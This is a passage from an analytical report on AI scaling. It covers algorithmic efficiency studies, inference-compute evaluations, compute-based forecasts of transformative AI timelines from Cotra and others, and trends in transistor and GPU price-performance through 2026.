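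Gopher and Chinchilla were the only comparable pair of large training runs, so there was little evidence for the rule at that scale. Even so, the rule had a large effect on planning, because it meant that growth in hardware called for matching growth in the supply of text.

### Small gains from most techniques

Developers also improve their methods, which lets them reach the same performance with less training compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold for language models between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible.

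They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most of the differences were small:

- A newer type of unit called SwiGLU improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17.
- A newer way of telling the network where each word stands in the text gave a factor of 1.44.
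- The best-known rule for adjusting the weights gave 1.67 over a much simpler one.
- Moving the step that keeps numbers inside the network at a similar size gave 1.87, and simplifying that step gave 1.09.
- Different schedules for the learning rate changed efficiency by less than 5 percent.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four components predicted a 3.55-fold change in efficiency, but replacing all four at once changed it only 1.33-fold. Removing a component from a system designed around it can reduce efficiency more than adding it to the original system would have raised it, so testing components one at a time tends to overstate each one's contribution.

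Together, the techniques in these experiments accounted for less than a factor of 10. Including published estimates for other techniques brought the total to less than a factor of 100, far short of 22,000.

### The Transformer's growing lead

The missing gains could come from methods whose advantage grows with compute. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with the LSTM, the leading language network before 2017. Unlike a Transformer, an LSTM reads text in order and updates a compact memory at each step.

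The experiments covered a range of model sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. A power law was fitted to the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9. This avoidable loss was 39.7 × C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute, and 74.9 × C^−0.089 for a Transformer with most of its components reverted to their early forms. The Transformer's larger constant raises its loss at small scale, but its exponent is larger in magnitude, so its loss falls faster as compute grows.

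| Training compute (FLOP) | Avoidable loss, LSTM | Avoidable loss, early Transformer | Compute the LSTM needs to match the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 6.23 | 6.41 | 0.7 times as much |
| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 2.82 | 14 times as much |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.12 | 1.53 | 130 times as much |
| 10²² | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1,300 times as much |

Only the second row lies within the range of the fit, and the others are extrapolated from the two lines. In the direct measurements, a fully modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. By contrast, the early and modern Transformers had almost the same exponent, so their relative efficiency stayed about the same at every scale.

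The switch from Kaplan's sizing rule to Chinchilla's is the other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identified. For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, they reconstructed the total gain since the LSTM as follows:

- The switch to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule gave a factor of 352.
- Chinchilla's rule gave another 3.7.
- All the other techniques together gave 2.6.

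The product of these gains is about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives the two scale-dependent changes 88 percent. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000.

Developers with little compute gained much less from the same inventions. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of doubling every two years.

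A single change of method can also look like continuing algorithmic progress. Suppose developers adopt the Transformer once, never improve it, and train larger models each year. Efficiency would appear to rise every year relative to the LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that much of the measured progress in algorithms is an artefact of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that an unchanged modern design would seem to improve by 63 percent a year against LSTMs and not at all against ordinary Transformers.

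### How a small test can miss a good method

Suppose a laboratory tries a new design at 10²⁰ FLOP and finds it needs four times as much compute as the standard design to reach the same performance. Most researchers would drop it. But if its relative efficiency grows as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, by a factor of 2.1 for each tenfold increase in compute, the two designs become equally efficient after a 70-fold increase. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the new design is five times as efficient.

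The laboratory would have to wait 2.6 years for the designs to draw level if its compute grew fivefold a year, or 12 years if it spent the same amount each year and relied on price-performance doubling every two years.

The Chinchilla rule is a real example of a method whose advantage appears only at large scale. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it performs about as well as Kaplan's sizing rule in the range that Kaplan's team tested, and the two diverge at larger scales. The mistake in Kaplan's rule made little difference in 2020 but became expensive as training runs grew, and researchers needed hundreds of training runs to correct it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case, in which a better algorithm has no effect until developers have enough training compute to exploit it.

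Small tests can also favour methods that stop helping at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study of data filtering, in which developers discard low-quality text before training. Filtering helped small runs, but its benefit shrank with compute until it was better to keep everything. A test at one scale can't show whether a method's benefit will grow or shrink with compute, so researchers have to test at several scales and compare how quickly each method improves. This is harder for those who can't afford the larger runs.

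### Objections: small models and missing data

The figures for large runs depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the scale for which Gundlach and colleagues draw conclusions. In a sensitivity test, Gundlach and colleagues kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction. Their estimate of the total gain, originally 3,360, then ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more secure, because it held in every case.

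LSTMs may also scale better than their measured exponent suggests. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

The study may understate its case by treating mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold improvement. Forethought cites two later studies, one that put the gain at 7-fold for 10²² FLOP and another that put it at 20-fold for 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates disagree badly, but both studies found that the gain increases with compute.

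The most serious omission is data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test and left out of their total. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had argued that better training text explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining publicly known model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained each combination with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored it on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for newer recipes.

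These results conflict less than they seem to. The oldest recipe, from 2019, was already a Transformer, so the experiment leaves out the switch to Transformers, which was the largest gain in the other study. Both studies found that later changes to the model brought modest gains at small scale. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare, and that better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Neither study measured data and design together at the scale of a leading model.

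Epoch AI gives one reason to take data seriously as an explanation even there. AI systems had recently improved a good deal without much growth in training compute, and a method that needs more compute to show its advantage doesn't explain that improvement well.

### Reasoning longer with a finished model

Developers can also use cheap computation after training. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to try different approaches and correct its own mistakes. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) shows that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition for strong high school students rises steadily with the logarithm of the compute used, both in training and in answering.

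OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12 percent of the problems in the 2024 competition. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74 percent. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83 percent, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent. Going from one attempt to 64 took 64 times as much computation and added 9 points, so the returns diminish much as they did in chess.

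Some of the jump from 12 to 74 percent came from the new training rather than from longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute would have, though answers then took much more compute to produce.

Reasoning models may depend on scale. Forethought notes that small models trained by reinforcement learning stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. It calls this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

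The computation needed to run a model also affects how developers train it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so the two totals are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training. The Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given amount of training computation, but doesn't account for the computation used to run the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter than this, because smaller models take less computation to run. Patel and Han say that leading models exceed the Chinchilla ratio by up to 100 times.

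### Success as a function of the token budget

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much extra computation at run time helps on longer tasks. It tested the models as agents, which use software tools over many steps, and gave each attempt a fixed token budget. Every doubling of the budget raised the success rate on computer security tasks by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. An attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average.

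AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of about 5 percentage points each time the tokens double. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, better hardware alone would add about 5 points in that time for the same money.

Older models gained less because they soon lost track of the task or failed to recover from errors. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the difference in time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. On security tasks, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across models released over the previous year was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, so a test with a low token limit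 can understate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

AI agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. Across 289 security and software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed grew in proportion to human working time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. No model could complete one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

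The benefit of more inference compute varies a great deal by field. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised compute budgets above those typically used in published tests and averaged the gains across six models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
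| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The low figures for the two software benchmarks partly reflect large starting budgets. On HealthBench, by contrast, using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its work, for instance by running a program.

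These scores are also higher than ordinary use would produce. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and counted a problem as solved if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each one was correct, but only 9 when it was not. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't give the model that feedback, and still has to pick the right answer from those it submits.

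## 2020–2025: The argument that this decade is unusual

If a method can fail at one scale and succeed at another, it matters how quickly developers move between scales. Several forecasters have argued from this speed that the 2020s, and perhaps the early 2030s, are unusually likely to produce transformative AI. This means AI that can do most of the work that now needs skilled people, including AI research. Their reasoning runs as follows:

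1. Nobody knows how much training compute transformative AI requires, and reasonable estimates differ by ten or more orders of magnitude.
2. Developers are crossing those orders of magnitude about four times as fast as they did before 2010.
3. Most of the speed comes from rising budgets, which must level off before one training run costs as much as a large economy produces.
4. The chance of reaching the required amount in a given year is therefore high while budgets rise and lower afterwards.

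The conclusion is about how the probability of transformative AI is spread over the years, not about the total probability. Someone who doubts that it will ever arrive could accept all four steps and agree that this is the most likely decade for it.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the required amount lies somewhere in the next 12 orders of magnitude and that each is equally likely. Each then has a probability of 1/12, or about 8.3 percent, and

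chance in a given year = 8.3% × orders of magnitude crossed in that year.

When training compute grows fourfold a year, developers cross 0.60 orders of magnitude out of a range of 12, so the yearly chance is 5 percent. Once spending is flat and only chips improve, compute grows 1.41-fold a year, developers cross only 0.15 orders of magnitude, and the chance falls to 1.25 percent. A wider range would lower both figures but keep the four-to-one ratio. Over 20 orders of magnitude, they would be 3 percent and 0.75 percent.

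Better algorithms also help developers reach the requirement sooner. Forecasters account for them by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it adds 0.48 orders of magnitude a year to effective compute. The yearly chance of reaching the requirement is then 9 percent while budgets rise and 5.2 percent afterwards, so the peak is much flatter than it is without algorithmic progress.

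However, algorithmic gains might slow along with compute growth, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and some ideas only help at large scale. If both slowed in the same proportion, algorithmic efficiency would grow by only about 1.3-fold a year once spending was flat. The yearly chance would then drop from 9 percent to 2.2 percent, and the peak would be as steep as in the case without algorithmic progress. The table compares the three cases, assuming budgets rise for eight more years.

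| Algorithmic efficiency | Yearly chance while budgets rise | Yearly chance afterwards | Total chance in the eight years | Years needed to cross the rest of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not improve | 5.0% | 1.25% | 40% | 48 |
| Triples every year | 9.0% | 5.2% | 72% | 5 |
| Triples every year, then slows in proportion to compute | 9.0% | 2.2% | 72% | 12 |

These are the chances as estimated at the start. After eight years without transformative AI, a forecaster would know that the requirement was not in the part of the range already crossed, and would have to spread all the probability over the rest. The chance in the ninth year would then be about 19 percent with steady algorithmic gains, twice the first-year chance, and about 2 percent with none. So the yearly chance, given that transformative AI has not yet arrived, falls only if total progress slows sharply when budgets level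 off.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the most detailed model of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI model with 2020 algorithms, based on quantities from biology that she called anchors.

Her main estimates start from a model that does about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thinking, ten times her central figure for the brain. Such a model would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Judging by existing networks, it would need about 10¹³ training examples, as Rohin Shah explains in a summary posted under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*. If the model has to act for H seconds before it finds out how well it did, training takes

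10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × H = 10²⁹ × H FLOP.

Cotra's own calculation used full probability distributions and gave a result about ten times higher. H was her biggest source of uncertainty. It could be as short as a second if predicting the next word teaches a model most of what it needs, or as long as several years if the model must practise long research projects from start to finish.

| Anchor | Central estimate of training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
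|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation over 32 years, adjusted upwards | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Large network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³⁰ to 10³³ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | Slightly above the short-feedback network | 10% |
| Large network, feedback within hours or days | 10³³ to 10³⁶ | 30% |
| Large network, feedback after weeks to years | 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ | 15% |
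| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, most of them with nervous systems as small as a tiny worm's. If each performed 10⁴ FLOP/s for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total would be 10⁴¹ FLOP. She also ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted those up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have already built a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic impact.

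In her forecast of available compute, Cotra assumed that budgets would level off. She expected the cost of the largest training run to rise from a few million dollars in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Under these assumptions, effective compute would grow by roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude a year until 2025, by 0.4 until spending reached its limit in the early 2040s, and by about 0.25 after that.

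Yet the model did not make the 2020s the most likely decade for transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, summarised its results for general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He gives a probability of more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100. The probability therefore rises by an average of less than 1 percentage point a year until 2036, about 2 points a year from then until 2055 and 0.7 points a year for the rest of the century. In the model, progress was fastest at the start, but Cotra put most of the probability on amounts of compute that developers would reach only later.

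In 2022 she moved the peak earlier, giving transformative AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. Her main reason was that AI could be transformative without being able to do all scientific work. If it could automate most of AI research, the resulting systems could soon do the rest. A model for that narrower job might also be smaller and learn from quicker feedback.

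Readers noticed that these figures imply a chance of 3.75 percent a year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1 percent a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that a short period of high yearly probability before a longer period of lower probability was not obviously a mistake, because spending was rising fast from a low level and could not keep rising like that without transformative AI to justify it. One reader accepted this but pointed out that nobody can be sure when the slowdown will come, so the forecast should decline gradually instead of dropping in 2040. This is a good correction, because averaging over many possible end dates for the spending boom keeps the probability higher during the boom years but removes the sudden drop after them.

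### Shulman, Aschenbrenner and Todd

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked with Open Philanthropy on such forecasts, gave a simpler version that needs only a lower and an upper limit, not detailed anchors. At the lower end, he thought it very unlikely that a program could match human intelligence with a tiny fraction of an insect brain's computation. At the upper end, he thought it implausible that engineers could do no better than blind evolution. Training adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces error, whereas the same fatal mutations recur again and again in evolution. He said that in the 2000s he would have spread his probability fairly evenly between these limits, with some weight on 10²⁵, 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations.

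Using the data of Sevilla and colleagues, Shulman said that developers were scaling up compute four times as fast as for most of AI's history. (The doubling times in that study give a ratio of 3.75.) He expected this growth to cover about half of the remaining distance to the evolution estimate within about ten years. If the probability of reaching AI is spread evenly over that distance, about half of it falls in those years, provided that AI is possible at all.

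Hardware alone would probably not cover half the distance from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the evolution estimate of 10⁴¹. The full distance is about 14 orders of magnitude, so half is seven. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year from $380 million in 2025, it will rise a thousandfold in five and a half years. That would add three orders of magnitude, and better chips would add about one more. Threefold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency would add another 2.6 over the same period, for a total of 6.6. Shulman's estimate of one half is therefore reasonable only if algorithms keep improving about that fast.

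Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that compute and algorithmic efficiency were each improving by about half an order of magnitude a year. He attributed the growth in compute mainly to investment and estimated that it was nearly five times as fast as Moore's law. He called a third source of progress "unhobbling", which meant making a model's existing abilities usable by giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. He thought it plausible that, if these trends continued, models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

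Aschenbrenner summed up the timing as "this decade or bust". He argued that all three kinds of growth depend partly on gains that developers can make only once. In his view, developers cannot raise budgets much beyond a trillion dollars, chips can become specialised for AI only once, and researchers find the easiest algorithmic improvements first. If he is right, algorithmic progress will slow at about the same time as growth in compute, as in the third row of the worked example.

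In *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave another reason to expect a joint slowdown. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) The number of AI researchers has also been growing quickly and, like the supply of chips and money, cannot keep growing at that rate. Todd expected all these limits to start to take effect around 2030. By then, either AI would be good enough to speed up its own development, or progress would slow considerably.

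### Is compute the right thing to count?

Spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude is a way of expressing ignorance, and forecasters with more specific views get different results. Cotra's weights, for example, give considerably more probability per order of magnitude to the range from 10³³ to 10³⁶ FLOP than to the range just above it. If the compute requirement probably lies just beyond what rising budgets can reach, the boom could end before compute reaches the most likely part of the range.

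A more basic doubt is that compute alone may not produce transformative AI, which Karnofsky named as one way the biological anchors could be too optimistic. Developers must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give a model a huge number of attempts at the tasks that matter, and he thought the last of these might be prohibitively difficult. On balance, he thought the estimates were more likely to be too cautious, because someone might find a much cheaper method than brute-force training.

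Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also count orders of magnitude but reach a much later date. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they note that the compute used for AI had grown by about nine or ten orders of magnitude over the previous decade or so, and that AI had gained abilities such as playing complex games. They ask how many more core abilities AI needs before it can transform the economy. If several are missing and each takes as much scaling as the earlier ones did, the compute boom will end before AI has them all. The argument depends on how one divides intelligence into abilities, which is at least as uncertain as the biological anchors.

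Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, treated computation as one requirement among many. They estimated a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043 by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, including inventing new algorithms, making cheap robots, hugely expanding chip production, and avoiding war and regulation. Their definition was demanding, requiring AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour.

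The least likely step, at 16 percent, was getting the running cost below that price. That figure is based on estimates that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and that hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain. Substituting Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would eliminate the gap, so the low total depends heavily on an unusually high estimate for the brain. The other steps are a fair reminder that a tenfold increase in compute does not by itself produce robots or factories.

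### Yudkowsky's attack on biological estimates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist known for his warnings about AI, rejected Cotra's whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute the next year in *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

Yudkowsky's central objection is that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn nothing about one from the other. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he writes that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He draws an analogy with energy. Nobody would forecast AI from the brain's energy use, because brains and computers obviously consume energy very differently. He argues that the comparison fails for computation too, but that people know too little about how either uses it to notice.

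This is a strong objection to any single anchor, but it weakens the argument about speed less. That argument depends on some probability being spread across a wide range, and Shulman's version takes little from biology except the two ends of that range. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander adds that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes Cotra's forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

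Yudkowsky also complained that estimates of this kind always put human-level AI about 30 years away. In Alexander's paraphrase, Yudkowsky predicts that someone will publish another such estimate two years before the end of the world. Moravec's record gives the complaint some support. In 1974 he expected human-level AI in about ten years, and in 1998 he expected it in about 30. Cotra's side answered that her method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years, so the date did not keep receding. Since then the date has become earlier, as forecasters have replaced her assumed growth rates with measured ones.

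Finally, Yudkowsky expected researchers to find new approaches that no extrapolation of compute could anticipate. He thought that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s to produce AI, another approach would probably do so first. Alexander judged in 2026 that no such shift had occurred and that progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable. But he also thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI well before 2050, although the reason was faster progress with the existing approach.

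In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms of the anchors but defended the method as useful for setting rough limits on when transformative AI might arrive. If even the evolution estimate comes within reach by 2100, transformative AI this century is plausible, but limits that wide cannot single out the 2020s.

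### The prior against living at a special time

The philosopher William MacAskill raised a more general doubt in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). He argued that because humanity could last a very long time, we should think it very unlikely, before looking at any evidence, that our own time is the most influential. If civilisation lasts a million years, the chance for any particular century is 1 in 10,000. Only very strong evidence can overcome such odds, and people easily find reasons to think their own era important. A decade that produced transformative AI would be a strong candidate for the most influential in history, so MacAskill's doubt also applies to the argument that this decade is unusual.

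Karnofsky's essay *This Can't Go On*, part of his series *Most Important Century*, argues from economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth at today's rate can therefore last for only a small part of a long history, whether it ends in stagnation, collapse or even faster growth. This makes the present unusual already, without relying on any forecast about AI.

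The same calculation is far more extreme for AI, where training compute growing fivefold a year would increase by a factor of 3 × 10⁷⁰ in about a century. The second and third steps of the argument, that growth is fast and that it cannot last, therefore rest on measurement and arithmetic, and a prior against living in special times does little to weaken them.

The prior has more force against the first step, because one might suspect forecasters of placing the requirement conveniently close to the present. But even if their estimate is only roughly right, a date near the present would not be much of a coincidence. Electronic computers have existed for less than a century, and growth of 1.41-fold a year covers 12 orders of magnitude in 80 years. If the requirement lies anywhere in that range, developers would reach it within a century of today even with flat budgets. The prior should make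 forecasters more careful about the range, but once they accept the range, they have little reason to prefer a later century. Karnofsky's essay also gives them little reason to prefer this decade to the next few.

### The forecasts in December 2026

Cotra's 2020 forecast now looks about 20 years too late, mainly because it underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. According to Astral Codex Ten, which draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, her assumptions implied growth of 3.6-fold a year. Crox's figure, based on Epoch AI's data and projections, was 10.7-fold. Over five years, these rates compound to increases of about 600-fold and 140,000-fold.

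Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of compute. But she expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by 30 percent a year, while Crox's figure was 200 percent. She based her number mostly on one study of image recognition, then lowered it, and warned readers that she had done very little research on the subject. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

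| Forecast | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | About 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AGI | About 30 years away |
| Crox's rerun of Davidson's model, 2025 | AGI | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027* | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| Lifland, of *AI 2027* | Full automation of coding | Early 2030s |
| Todd, 2026 | Something like AGI | 2029–2030 if trends continue, 2027–2028 if they speed up |

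Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gave their dates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*. The last row comes from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026). The forecasts are not fully comparable, because coding is only part of what transformative AI must do and writers define AGI differently. They are also not independent, because several extrapolate the same few trends. Forecasters have also raised their estimates of the current pace of progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) says that its author had expected progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be considerably faster.

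With newer growth rates, Cotra's anchors also roughly show how much of the range developers have crossed. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, a run of Grok 4's size at the end of 2026 is equivalent to somewhat less than 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and any larger undisclosed run would be equivalent to more. Developers have therefore passed the estimate based on a human lifetime and are near the bottom of the range for large networks with quick feedback. Half of Cotra's total weight lies below roughly 10³⁴·⁵ FLOP, another four and a half orders of magnitude up. At 10.7-fold growth a year, developers would reach that level in 2031.

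Budgets may level off before then. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that growth in compute will likely start to slow around 2029. If spending stopped growing at the end of that year, developers would reach the halfway point in 2032 if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling, or in 2035 if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute. Under Cotra's original growth rates, a plateau in budgets could have delayed the halfway point by decades. At the newer rates, the delay would be one to four years, because developers would already be close to that point when spending levelled off.

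## How long chips can keep improving: the record to 2026

Once budgets level off, training compute can grow only as fast as chips improve. The forecasts above mostly assume that the amount of computation a dollar buys will then keep doubling about every two years. We can't judge whether that is realistic from Moore's law alone, because transistor counts, chip speed and price-performance no longer grow at the same rate. Transistor counts are growing more slowly than they used to, while AI chips have continued to double in speed in less than two years.

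### Transistors: fewer doublings and little saving

The newest evidence on transistor counts comes from a database that Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at MIT compiled, which MIT released on 17 November 2026 (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). A graph of CPUs from 1975 to 2025 shows that the average number of transistors per chip each year has fallen behind a line that doubles every two years. Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". Physics World dates the slower pace to the mid-2010s.

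The industry also expects transistors to shrink slowly. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites the 2022 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast in which the gate pitch, the distance between the gates of neighbouring transistors, falls from 48 nanometres in the most advanced chips to 38 nanometres by 2037. Those chips are made with a process called "3 nm", which is a product name rather than a measurement. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in both length and width, a given area would hold (48 ÷ 38)², or about 1.6, times as many. Doubling every two years over the same 15 years would give about 180 times as many.

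Manufacturers are therefore looking for gains elsewhere. According to *The pace of progress 4 years later*, several items on the roadmap have been delayed considerably, partly because chipmakers now get more from advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon closely together, and from designing circuits and manufacturing processes jointly. Manufacturers are also moving the power-supply wires to the back of the chip. In June 2026 IBM unveiled a prototype with a "nanostack" design that doubles transistor density, though a prototype gives little indication of what the chips will cost.

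Cost was the point of Moore's original article, and here the slowdown may matter more than it does for density. The relation is

cost per transistor = cost per unit of area ÷ transistors per unit of area.

For decades, transistor density rose much faster than the cost of making a square millimetre of chip. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that manufacturing cost per unit of area has recently increased and that design costs rise as chips become more complex. If a new generation fits 1.5 times as many transistors into an area that costs 1.4 times as much, each transistor is only 7 percent cheaper. According to an article on Tufts University's website, the fall in cost per transistor has slowed or even stalled over the past decade.

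### AI chips have improved faster

If transistors are barely getting cheaper, a dollar can buy more computation only when each transistor does more useful work, as has happened in AI chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted exponential trends to 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. The bit counts in the table show how much memory each number takes up, so 16-bit arithmetic is less precise than 64-bit.

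| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit arithmetic | 62% | 1.43 |
| Speed, 32-bit arithmetic | 51% | 1.67 |
| Speed, 64-bit arithmetic | 20–40% | 2.05–3.79 |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% | 2.5 |

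Part of the increase in speed comes from larger and more expensive chips. Among the fastest GPUs of each year, launch prices rose by 23 percent a year, and rated power rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. 16-bit speed per dollar doubled every two years, the pace the forecasts assume.

The price data are weak, however. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its most advanced chips and often negotiates them with large customers, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of their per-dollar figures. All the speeds are theoretical peaks, which chips can sustain only briefly.

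Epoch AI had earlier found slower growth, at 36 percent a year for 16-bit speed and 30 percent for 16-bit speed per dollar. It sampled 170 devices from several makers and treated matrix units separately from ordinary arithmetic units. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined the two because they compete for space on the same chip. Their approach better measures what a buyer of AI chips gets, but it also counts the one-time switch to matrix units as part of the trend.

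### Gains that chipmakers can make only once

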